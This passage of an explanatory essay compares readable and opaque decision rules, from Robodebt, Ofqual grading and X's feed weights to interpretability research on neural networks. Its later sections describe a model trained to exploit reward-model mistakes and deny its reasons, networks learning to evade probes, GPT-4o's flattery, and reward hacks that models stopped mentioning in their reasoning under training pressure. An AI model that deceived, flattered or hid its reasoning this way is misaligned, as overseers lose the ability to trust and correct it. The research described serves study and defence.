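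The objective was publicly known, though. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries compared how accurately ten widely used products, including this one, predicted cost. Researchers had also known for at least two decades that the US health system spends less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs. Anyone who knew both facts could have suspected the bias, but measuring it required access to the medical records.

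Doctors could correct the scores when they decided whom to enrol, but they changed little. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random from patients with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health.

### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, pays unemployed people every fortnight and reduces the payment if they earned wages in that fortnight. Under a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and became known as Robodebt, it compared the income people had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the figures did not match and the person did not supply payslips or other evidence, Centrelink spread the income in the tax records evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year, and calculated a debt from the average.

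Suppose, with simplified rules, that the benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of wages above $100. Mia earns $2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she truthfully reports no earnings and receives $550 each time, or $7,150 in total, so she owes nothing.

Her income for the year is $26,000, which comes to $1,000 a fortnight when divided by 26. With wages of $1,000, her benefit would have been

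$550 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $100.

The software therefore calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights, and she gets a bill for $5,850. The calculation would have been right if she had earned the same amount every fortnight. It is wrong because it counts some of her wages as income in months when she had no job. Many people who claim unemployment benefit work for only part of the year.

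Brooks's warning about payroll programs that ignore an awkward tax rule applies here. The law required Centrelink to assess each fortnight separately, and averaging was simple only because it ignored that requirement. Before the scheme, staff more often asked employers for the missing details. Dropping that work let Centrelink increase its reviews from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week in late 2016, and the government expected to save more than A$1 billion.

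People detected the fault quickly. A Royal Commission later found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging did not comply with the law. They could give that advice from a description of the method, without seeing any software. By January 2017, a few months after Centrelink automated the process, journalists and campaigners were explaining the error with examples much like Mia's. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, decided in several cases that an average could not prove a debt.

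Centrelink nevertheless continued the averaging for more than two years. It did not appeal against Carney's decisions, so no higher court ruled on the question. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people could not rely on them. Centrelink's letters did not explain the averaging clearly. People who wanted to dispute a debt had to find payslips that could be several years old, and many paid instead.

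The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court declared one woman's debt invalid with the government's consent. In 2021, another Federal Court judge approved a class action settlement and said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$750 million of this and agreed to return it. It also paid A$112 million in the settlement and agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million. In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts.

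Hoare expected the faults of a simple design to be obvious, and in this case he was largely right. But the people who saw the fault had no power to stop the scheme, and the officials who did had promised savings that depended on it. The inspectable rule helped critics prove their point, but the government had no reason to listen until a court was about to rule.

### Grades from a school's past results

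England cancelled its school exams in the summer of 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers sent the exam regulator, Ofqual, the grade they expected each pupil to get and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. Ofqual thought the expected grades too generous, so in larger classes it used only the ranking. It worked out how many pupils at a school should get each grade with the formula

share of pupils = C + r × (q − p).

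Here C is the share of the school's recent pupils who got the grade. The other terms adjust for differences between this year's pupils and earlier ones. q is the share of this year's pupils who would normally get the grade, judging by results from earlier in their schooling, p is the same figure for the school's recent pupils, and r is the fraction of this year's pupils with earlier results on record. Suppose 10% of a school's recent chemistry pupils got an A, q is 20%, p is 15% and r is 0.8. Then 10% + 0.8 × (20% − 15%) = 14% of this year's pupils get an A, or seven in a group of 50. The As go to the pupils their teacher ranked highest, after any who get an A*.

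A pupil at a school where nobody had recently got the top grade was therefore unlikely to get it, however good her own work was. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades because the statistics were too unreliable for so few pupils, and slightly larger classes got a mixture of teachers' grades and statistical ones. This favoured private schools, which teach more small classes.

On 13 August 2020, pupils received their A-level results and learned that Ofqual had lowered about 39% of their teachers' grades. Ofqual published the full method the same day, in a report of more than 300 pages, and outsiders could soon explain how the formula had treated particular schools. Four days later, the government abandoned the formula and let pupils have their teachers' grades if these were higher, but many had already lost their university places. The share of A-levels with one of the top two grades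 rose to about 38%, from about 25% the year before, which made the new grades hard to compare with those of other years.

The main objection to the formula was that it could not determine whether a particular pupil deserved a particular grade, which was what pupils and universities wanted to know. This objection did not depend on the formula's details. Ofqual had said months earlier that it would use schools' past results, and the government had told it to keep the overall distribution of grades close to that of earlier years, which the formula roughly did. In July, Parliament's Education Committee asked Ofqual to publish the model in time for others to examine it. Scotland dropped a similar method on 11 August, two days before the English results.

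Robodebt and the exam formula were both simple, but after outsiders found the faults, Robodebt lasted for years and the exam formula for four days. The exam formula affected hundreds of thousands of pupils at once, and they could compare their results the same morning. The government also already had teachers' grades to use instead, at little cost to the Treasury. Robodebt's victims received separate letters over several years, and withdrawing the debts meant returning hundreds of millions of dollars. However, the public could read the full exam formula only after Ofqual had used it. With access to it in July, an outside statistician could have run it on a few schools and shown the problem in time to change it.

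### Faults that never become cases

These two scandals don't show that simple rules do more harm than complex ones, because writers learn about failures only after someone has noticed them. Suppose governments use 100 simple rules and 100 opaque ones, and 20 of each are seriously flawed. If outsiders discover 15 of the flawed simple rules and five of the flawed opaque ones, a list of scandals will contain three times as many simple rules, even though both kinds are flawed equally often.

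The fault in the health score nearly went undiscovered. Researchers found it because one hospital gave them unusually complete data, and few similar products have had such an audit. Cofone and Strandburg mention a program Amazon built to screen job applications that put women at a disadvantage. Amazon discovered this through its own tests, and the public learned of it from a news report in 2018. Nobody knows how many companies have found such a fault without disclosing it, or have never checked for one.

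The list also leaves out readable rules that someone corrected before they did harm, since deleting a bad line from a draft scorecard does not make the news. Both omissions make readable rules look worse than they are. On the other hand, the list would not include a readable rule whose fault lay in its hidden objective, because reading the rule would not reveal it. Cases like these can show how a failure happened and what someone needed to see to find it, but they cannot be used to estimate failure rates for either kind of rule.

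### X publishes its weights

X, formerly Twitter, has published its main ranking rule several times, and has disclosed more of it than most large platforms have of theirs. In each published version, the feed ranks posts by a weighted sum of a neural network's predictions, such as the chance that a particular user will like, reply to or report a post.

The code X released in 2023 didn't contain the weights. Arvind Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that X published them separately because it changes them often and stores them elsewhere. Narayanan considered them the most important part of the release because no major platform had published such a formula before. The weights were missing again from the code X released in January 2026, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of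 X's Algorithm Published*. X added the current weights on 13 August, according to Antipov's Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

The table compares the August weights with those of 2023, some of which Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* listed. A dash means that the published list has no separate weight for the action:

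| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author responds to | 75 | – |
| Copying the post's link | – | 20 |
| "Not interested" (in 2023, negative feedback generally) | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The 2023 figure for a reply comes from *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of how the ranking spreads false posts. Early reports, such as *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, put the weight of a reply at 27 times that of a retweet. X updated its file soon after the first release, which probably explains the difference.

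Anyone can calculate the effect of such a change. Suppose a user has a 4% chance of liking an angry political post and a 2% chance of replying to it, while for a holiday photograph the chances are 20% and 0.5%. If nothing else differs, the political post scores 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 13.5 = 0.29 under the 2023 weights and the photograph scores 0.17, so the political post ranks higher. Under the 2026 weights, the political post scores 0.12 and the photograph scores 0.125, so the photograph ranks higher.

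xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the description that accompanied the code in May, announces that the company has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". The network now learns from each user's history of likes, replies and shares, without measures of relevance designed by engineers. But the weighted sum remained, and X still sets its weights separately. The network of 2023 had also learned its predictions from data. The change therefore made the predictions harder to interpret and left the sum about as readable as before, once X published the weights.

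Readers still misunderstood the weights. After the August release, some concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 ÷ 0.5 = 468. The next day X's developers explained in the code that the weights multiply the predicted chance that a user will report a post, not the number of reports it has received. On average, that chance is less than a thousandth of the chance of a like. Antipov adds that if people open a post from a group chat link and report it together, their reports should not affect its ranking in the same way, because X counts negative reactions for this purpose only when the post appeared in someone's home feed.

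A reader of the weights also can't calculate where a real post will appear, because that requires the network's predictions, which depend on each user's private history. In 2023 X withheld the trained models, the data, and most of the code for training the models that detect rule-breaking posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) traced the live system through the released code as it stood after changes in 2025, and found 13 places where the system depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The release also contained 2023 code that the system no longer used, including 36 references to parameters that a careless auditor could have mistaken for missing parts of the live system.

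The August release filled some of these gaps. It included the production code for training the network, with artificial data for experiments, and the code that hides posts labelled as spam or abuse. X also began testing a tool that gives selected users a summary of the labels that may have limited their posts' reach. A user who has lost readers may find that summary more useful than the code.

Reading the code is a poor way to discover the feed's social effects. An experiment by Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (summarised in Nature Asia, 2026) found that the feed showed people more conservative and activist posts, and fewer posts from traditional news outlets, than a chronological feed did, although none of the published weights refers to politics. An earlier audit of Twitter, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found that the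 posts the ranking chose left users with a worse opinion of their political opponents than posts in chronological order did. The large weight on replies makes this result less surprising, but only a comparison of real feeds could establish it. Narayanan makes a similar point about paying subscribers. The 2023 code multiplied their posts' scores by two to four, but their audience might have grown by more or less than that, because users' reactions affect what the software shows next.

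Published details also go out of date. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) reports that in early 2026 people were still repeating advice based on the old weight of 75, although nobody outside the company could confirm that it still applied. Mick, a user who follows each release, reports in *X AI Algorithm Update* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December in four steps. He also reports that X has created labels for posts that fish for replies, and that predicted replies are not supposed to count for such posts. One switch that controls this is missing from the public code, so he can't tell whether the change is live. If it is, X is responding to gaming by adjusting a public rule, which companies often say they cannot do.

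### Teachers and a secret score

A court in Texas had to decide whether a public employer could dismiss workers based on scores the workers could not check. Houston's school district rated teachers partly by value-added scores, which compare pupils' test results with what their earlier results would predict and attribute the difference to the teacher. The software company SAS calculated the scores and treated its method as a trade secret. The district did not verify the scores.

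The teachers' union and several teachers sued. In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, allowed their constitutional due process claim to go to trial because they had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. A teacher could lose her job because of a data error she had no way to discover. The district had also told teachers that it could not correct a single score after the calculations were complete, because a new analysis might change everyone else's.

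Smith rejected the teachers' separate argument that the scores were too unreliable to use at all, because the law required only a rational connection with the district's aims. He also did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. He wrote that if a public agency's use of a secret method violates due process, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy and leave the secret intact. The district settled in October 2017. It agreed not to dismiss teachers because of their value-added scores while the teachers had no way to verify them, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

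Through the case, the district lost a tool that might have been accurate, because nobody could tell whether it was. The case provides no evidence of how many scores were wrong, and the ruling was a preliminary one by a single trial court. US courts have not all taken the same view. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had allowed judges to consider secret COMPAS scores when sentencing, provided that the scores did not decide the sentence.

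Publishing the method would have helped Houston's teachers less than publishing a scorecard would help Anna, because a value-added score depends on the results of thousands of other pupils, and a teacher could not recompute hers without their records. The district could have used the average improvement of her own class, which she could check in an evening. But that measure would penalise teachers whose pupils were likely to improve slowly for other reasons. The more complicated calculation is partly meant to be fairer to those teachers, but an independent auditor with access to the data would still need to check it.

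### Explanation duties in Europe

European law gives people a more general right to an explanation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted these words on 27 February 2025 in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because her credit was inadequate according to the agency's automated assessment. The agency cited trade secrecy in refusing to explain the assessment fully.

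The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

If Anna lived in the EU and her lender's software refused her automatically, the lender could not satisfy her by sending the 400 trees. It could instead tell her that she would have got the loan without the missed payment, which can be true whether the model is an ensemble or a scorecard. The ruling therefore does not require an inspectable design, but it creates a risk for lenders that use looser post-hoc explanations, because an explanation that misdescribes the model would not give the principles "actually applied".

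The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that generally let companies refuse access if it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must now show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. Cofone and Strandburg favour a similar arrangement for rules that people could game. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, the Court had already ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision itself when it produces a score on which a lender relies heavily, so the agency and the lender cannot avoid the duty by each claiming that the other one decided.

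Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. When an organisation bases a decision about someone on the output of a "high-risk" system, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rule, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it can apply when a loan officer makes the final choice. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret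 the output, but it doesn't require the model itself to be readable.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 and most of the duties on these systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the sections that classify high-risk systems and govern their design, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. But Article 86 depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so if the classification rules were delayed, lenders could argue that the right had no effect until those rules applied.

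A rule like Robodebt's would fall outside the Act regardless of the Act's starting date or list of uses. The preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so dividing a year's income by 26 would not count as AI. A scorecard that a loan officer drew up by hand would also fall outside the Act, but the same card could fall within it if a computer had learned the points from past loans. The GDPR makes no such distinction, and someone in Mia's position could use it to demand an explanation of a fully automated debt calculation.

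## Neural networks and the attempt to make their objectives readable

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the health software because they knew exactly what its manufacturer had trained it to predict. Developers of large neural networks also know what they trained their systems to do, but they can infer less from this about the finished system, because a network can learn to pursue a different objective.

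A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through many rounds of multiplication and addition. Training sets its weights, the numbers it multiplies by, and a large network has billions of them. The objective of the training is easy to read. A language model first learns to predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give the usual formula, which in words is

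training loss = average of −ln(probability the network gave to the actual next token).

A token the network gave a 90% chance adds 0.11 to the sum, and one it gave a 10% chance adds 2.30. Software repeatedly changes every weight a little to lower the average. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the software changes the weights to favour outputs that earn high scores from people or other programs.

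The formula remains in the training software. The finished network consists of weights, and its aim isn't written anywhere in them. An instruction such as "book me the cheapest flight" is only an input, and the weights determine what the network does with it.

### What the training rewards and what the network learns

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave an example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a network to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later put the coin somewhere else, the network still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

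The training objective was right, since it rewarded only getting the coin. But the coin was at the far end of every training level, so training could not favour getting the coin over going to the far end. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels largely solved the problem, but designers can only make this kind of change for differences they have thought of.

A forum essay, *We cannot directly choose an AGI's utility function*, applies the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what people can. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. The essay argues that well-known warnings about AI mislead beginners by describing a machine told to cure cancer or count grains of sand, as if a programmer could simply enter the goal. In reinforcement learning, the programmer's goal guides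 a search for a network that scores well. The resulting network may follow fixed habits or pursue a proxy that correlated with the reward. Developers also sometimes add a reward for discovering anything new, to keep a system learning when other rewards are rare, and this can create aims unrelated to the task. The essay predicts that early AGIs will have several conflicting aims and no consistent utility function.

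A scorecard can also have a bad objective if its designer chose a bad proxy. But it only adds up points, so it has no aims of its own that could differ from the designer's.

### Separate parts for predicting, valuing and planning

One way to make a system's objective easier to read is to put it in a separate module. In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed a design with a world model that predicts the results of each action, a cost module that scores those predictions, and an actor that searches for the actions with the best scores. The designers would fix part of the cost module, and training could not change that part.

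Suppose a warehouse robot works this way. It scores 10 for an order that arrives on time, 0 for a late one and −50 for a broken one, and it chooses the action with the highest expected score:

expected score = sum over outcomes of (probability × score).

If the robot drives fast, it predicts a 90% chance of arriving on time and a 10% chance of breaking the order, which gives 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If it drives slowly, it predicts a 60% chance of arriving on time and otherwise a late but intact order, which gives 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it drives slowly. A manager who thinks it should have hurried can check whether the robot overestimates breakages or whether the company has set the penalty for them too high, and can correct either mistake without changing the other setting. An ordinary network mixes its predictions and preferences in the same weights.

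The format also lets designers choose almost any aim. The essay on AGI cites John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if they were maximising an expected score of this kind.

Chess programs have long had separate parts: a perfect world model, which is the rules of chess, a planner that searches through possible moves, and an objective, which is to win. But no computer can search every game to its end, so the program has to estimate how good an unfinished position is. Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, used to do this with a formula its programmers wrote, which assigned points for things like pawns and a safe king. They added a small neural network in 2020 and deleted the formula in 2023, because the network judged positions better. Anyone can still read Stockfish's objective, but not why it rates one position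 above another.

Outside games, nobody can write down the world model either, so a network has to learn it. Tailcalled, a commenter on the AGI essay, thought designers could still state an objective if they could find the relevant quantities inside the learned model. They would need to find only a few everyday quantities, such as the number of grains of sand, without having to interpret the rest of the model. Another commenter doubted that researchers would learn to read world models in time. Tailcalled accepted that each quantity might take special work to find, and that sand would be easier to find than goodness.

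To find sand in the model, engineers would look for something that behaves as they expect sand to behave. If their physics is slightly wrong, or the model represents sand differently, they may label the wrong thing "sand". The objective would then be written as "number of grains of sand" but refer to something else.

### A readable objective can still be wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known objection to short objectives in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagines a machine that resets time until a chosen outcome happens. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and because the machine doesn't understand speech, you set it to maximise her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The machine also has a regret button, and it treats any future in which you press the button as very bad. As you reach for it,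 a burning beam falls and kills you, so you never press it.

Both parts of this objective are short and clear. Adding "and she must be alive" helps a little, but she might then survive with terrible injuries, and each further condition leaves something else out. Yudkowsky concluded that a wish is safe only if it includes all of human morality, which may not fit into any statement short enough to check. A commenter on the AGI essay cites a related point by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a system which maximises some quantities tends to push the others to extremes. If the warehouse scored its robot only on punctuality, the robot would drive fast and break one order in ten.

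This is an argument against relying on a short objective, but not against being able to read it. A careful reader could notice that "distance from the building" leaves out survival, but nobody could find that omission by reading a billion weights. Omissions are harder to notice in real cases. The health software's objective was public for years before anyone measured how the software treated Black patients. Yudkowsky's machine also has unlimited power, and a short objective can be quite safe for a system with few options, such as Stockfish, which can only move chess pieces.

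The more practical objection is that nobody knows how to build a system with a readable objective that can compete with the best language models, which are large networks trained end to end. Researchers who want to read these networks have mostly given up on a separate component for the objective and have tried instead to make the networks' workings more readable.

### Networks with most of their connections removed

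Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried this at OpenAI by removing most of the connections in transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron is connected to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated tasks. Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models.

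They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether text in code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task, which is good evidence that the network used it.

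The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, a component called an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. A reader can follow every step, as they can with the lender's scorecard.

Reading another circuit revealed a fault in how the network closes lists. It must use one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. The network detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the text so far. Two brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but the same two in 200 tokens give only 0.01. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had read, failed in the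 same way. This is the kind of benefit Hoare expected from simple designs, since inspecting the mechanism let the researchers find the error before they had seen it cause a failure.

But the researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they had chosen for looking simple. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability, both to train and to run, partly because computer chips are very good at multiplying full blocks of numbers and gain little when most of the numbers are zero. Gao and colleagues wrote that such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

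Making a network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both its ability and its readability. But researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists the computing required and the limit on size as problems.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured how much of a sparse network a person could understand without choosing a task first. They deleted one weight at a time, recorded where in a text the network's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test each rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied.

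Suppose that deleting a weight raises the network's loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies brings the loss back to 2.002, so the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. Restoring it everywhere else brings the loss down only to 2.009, or 10% of the effect. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim accepted a rule if the first figure was at least 75% and the second at most 25%, and if it applied to no more than half of the text. The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed reliably on new text:

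| Network | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code by Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, same design and stories | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on general text | 0.4% |

In the sparse networks, about a quarter of the weights that mattered most to the predictions had such a rule. So sparsity makes a large difference, but most of the remaining weights still have no short description that works. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. And these networks finish lines of code and children's stories, so there is no need to ask about their aims.

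### Making a network answer through named concepts

A concept-bottleneck model is a network that must compute its answer from concepts that people have named. A lender's network could estimate concepts such as "steady income" and "regular saving" from Anna's bank statements, then compute her score as a weighted sum of those estimates. The last step would be as readable as a scorecard, but the part of the network that made the estimates would not.

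Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs built a language model of this kind, Steerling-8B, with eight billion weights. Their software collected hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from millions of documents, merged them into about 33,000 concepts, and labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with those concepts. Just before the network chooses a token, it passes its internal state through a layer that splits the state into contributions from these concepts and a remainder. The score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions, so a user can see which concepts raised it, and can strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining the model.

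This has much smaller drawbacks than removing connections. The extra layer holds 4% of the weights. Madsen and colleagues trained networks of different sizes with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing, and found a small loss of performance that did not grow with scale. Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with two to 16 times as much computing. That comparison can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training, so the paired tests are better evidence. In those tests, larger networks also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied on them more.

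Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that the concept layer made more than 84% of the contribution to each token. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, pointed out that the company had trained the concepts to match human labels, and suggested that this could make the model look readable even if the concepts had no real effect on what it does.

The design partly answers this objection because the score is the sum of the concepts' contributions, so changing a concept changes the output. But training cannot guarantee that a concept means only what its label suggests. The lender's network might slightly raise "steady income" for people from certain postcodes because this made its predictions more accurate, and a reader would see only a favourable income. Nearly all of the computing also happens in the layers before the concepts, so a reader can learn that a sentence drew on "medical dosage"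 and "reassurance" without learning why the network was reassuring someone. An objective such as winning the user's approval might not appear in the list of concepts.

### Looking for an objective that someone planted

Developers who cannot design a model so that its objective is readable can try to find the objective afterwards. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which one team trained a model to have a secret objective and four other teams tried to discover it.

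The objective concerned reward models. Many developers train a second network, the reward model, to imitate people's ratings, and then train a chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, on documents that described these mistakes as real. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of the mistakes and to deny its reasons when asked.

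The researchers kept five mistakes out of this second stage to find out what the model had learned. The model still exploited those five, as well as new ones that the researchers described to it later. A model that had learned only 47 separate habits would have had no reason to do this. The only thing these behaviours had in common was that the documents had linked them to high scores, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. This is a good practical definition of a learned objective, since it predicts behaviour that nobody trained.

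Three of the four teams found the objective. All three had access to the training data and discovered the documents about reward models there, while the fourth had no access and failed. The fastest team needed 90 minutes of one researcher's time. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a network's internal activity as many features, a lot of which people can name. They gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviour and looked at which features became active.

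Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data with the same sentence led to the same documents, so finding them did not require looking inside the model. The autoencoder was more useful when the auditor started from a recipe to which the model had oddly added chocolate. A search for similar text found only more recipes, whereas the features active while the model was adding the chocolate included some about reward models' mistakes. Turning those features on and off changed whether the chocolate appeared, so they were part of the cause.

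An easier technique also helped. The researchers had trained the model to hide its objective when it wrote the assistant's half of the conversation, but not when it wrote the user's. When they let it write both, the user turns it produced included pointed questions about reward models.

The experiment is encouraging, but the auditors had advantages they would lack with a real fault. They knew there was something to find, and a small set of documents explained everything. Anthropic warns against expecting that elsewhere. In the coin game, for example, no document mentions the end of the level. Four teams are also too few to compare methods, but other researchers can now practise on the same problem because Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a public copy of the model and its training data.

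The result also bears on what organisations should disclose, because access to a system's training data was more useful than access to the system alone. The team without the data failed even though it could query the model as much as it liked, just as Anna could test a lender's website with invented applications.

### Choosing what a network learns from each example

Auditors look for a bad objective after training has produced it, but Goodfire, a company that makes tools for reading networks, wants developers to watch the objective form during training and change it. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* compares ordinary training to a lottery ticket, because developers choose the data and the reward and then find out what they got.

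Goodfire's example is a set of mathematics solutions written in the style of a pirate. A model trained on them gets better at mathematics and also starts talking like a pirate. Each solution changes the weights in a particular direction, and Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to split that direction into named parts. Some relate to arithmetic and others to pirate speech, encouraging language, or sentences that begin with "So". A developer could then keep the arithmetic and discard the rest. Goodfire also imagines a language model that makes this choice for every training example, guided by a written statement of the values the developer wants.

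Simply deleting the pirate part doesn't work, because the data still rewards pirate speech and the network learns to produce it in some other way that the tool doesn't detect. Probes, small programs that use a network's internal activity to detect things such as false statements, have a similar problem. If developers train a network not to trigger the probe, it may learn to make false statements that the probe misses.

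Goodfire reports a way around this for hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with apparent confidence. It ran the probe on a frozen copy of the network and rewarded the network being trained when the probe detected no hallucinations in its text. Training could therefore change the text but not the copy that the probe examined. Hallucinations became less common over billions of tokens of training. The probe also still worked on the trained network, which surprised the researchers.

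The network could still learn to write false statements that look true to the frozen copy, and Goodfire claims only that this hasn't happened in its experiments so far. It also admits that a tool used in training is no longer an independent test, and suggests reserving some tools for testing. This would work best if the tools fail in different ways, because a network that has learned to evade one may also evade others that rely on similar features.

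Goodfire's methods can so far shape fairly simple behaviours such as hallucination, and Goodfire describes control over complicated ones as a long-term aim. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) takes a more theoretical approach, offering a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. This could help developers find out why a bad trait is spreading before they try to remove it.

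### Written specifications of behaviour

Several developers publish long documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These documents explain, for example, what a model should do when a user's request conflicts with the instructions of the business that provides the service. They state a developer's intentions far more fully than a scorecard does.

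But a specification describes the network that the developer wants. Developers use it in training to write examples or grade answers, and the resulting network may not conform to it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, even though the Model Spec prohibited this. The company withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signals that had limited flattery, and that it had not been testing for flattery before releases.

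The specification was still useful. Because OpenAI had published its intention, outsiders could call the flattery a failure by the company's own standard without having to argue about whether it was deliberate. That is much of what Kroll wanted from design records. But finding the failure required testing or using the model, not just reading the specification.

A programmer can sometimes prove that software meets its specification, for example by using Hoare's assertions, but only when the specification is mathematically exact. An instruction such as "Do not flatter the user" is not exact, so a developer can only use examples to test whether a model follows it. Anthropic's researchers add that such tests can mislead if a model has learned how its developers grade it, because it may then behave correctly during the test for the wrong reason.

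### Penalising what a model writes about its reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading this text is the most convenient way for developers to see what a model is trying to do, because it is in ordinary language and needs no special architecture. A model that is about to cheat on a programming task will often mention it, for example by noting that it could make the tests pass without fixing the bug. Developers call such cheating reward hacking because the model earns the reward without doing the task, just as an applicant can game a credit score.

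It might seem sensible to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a hack. Google has estimated what happens when training puts pressure on the reasoning directly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened in an existing small training run that did not produce any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures:

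| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the answers associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

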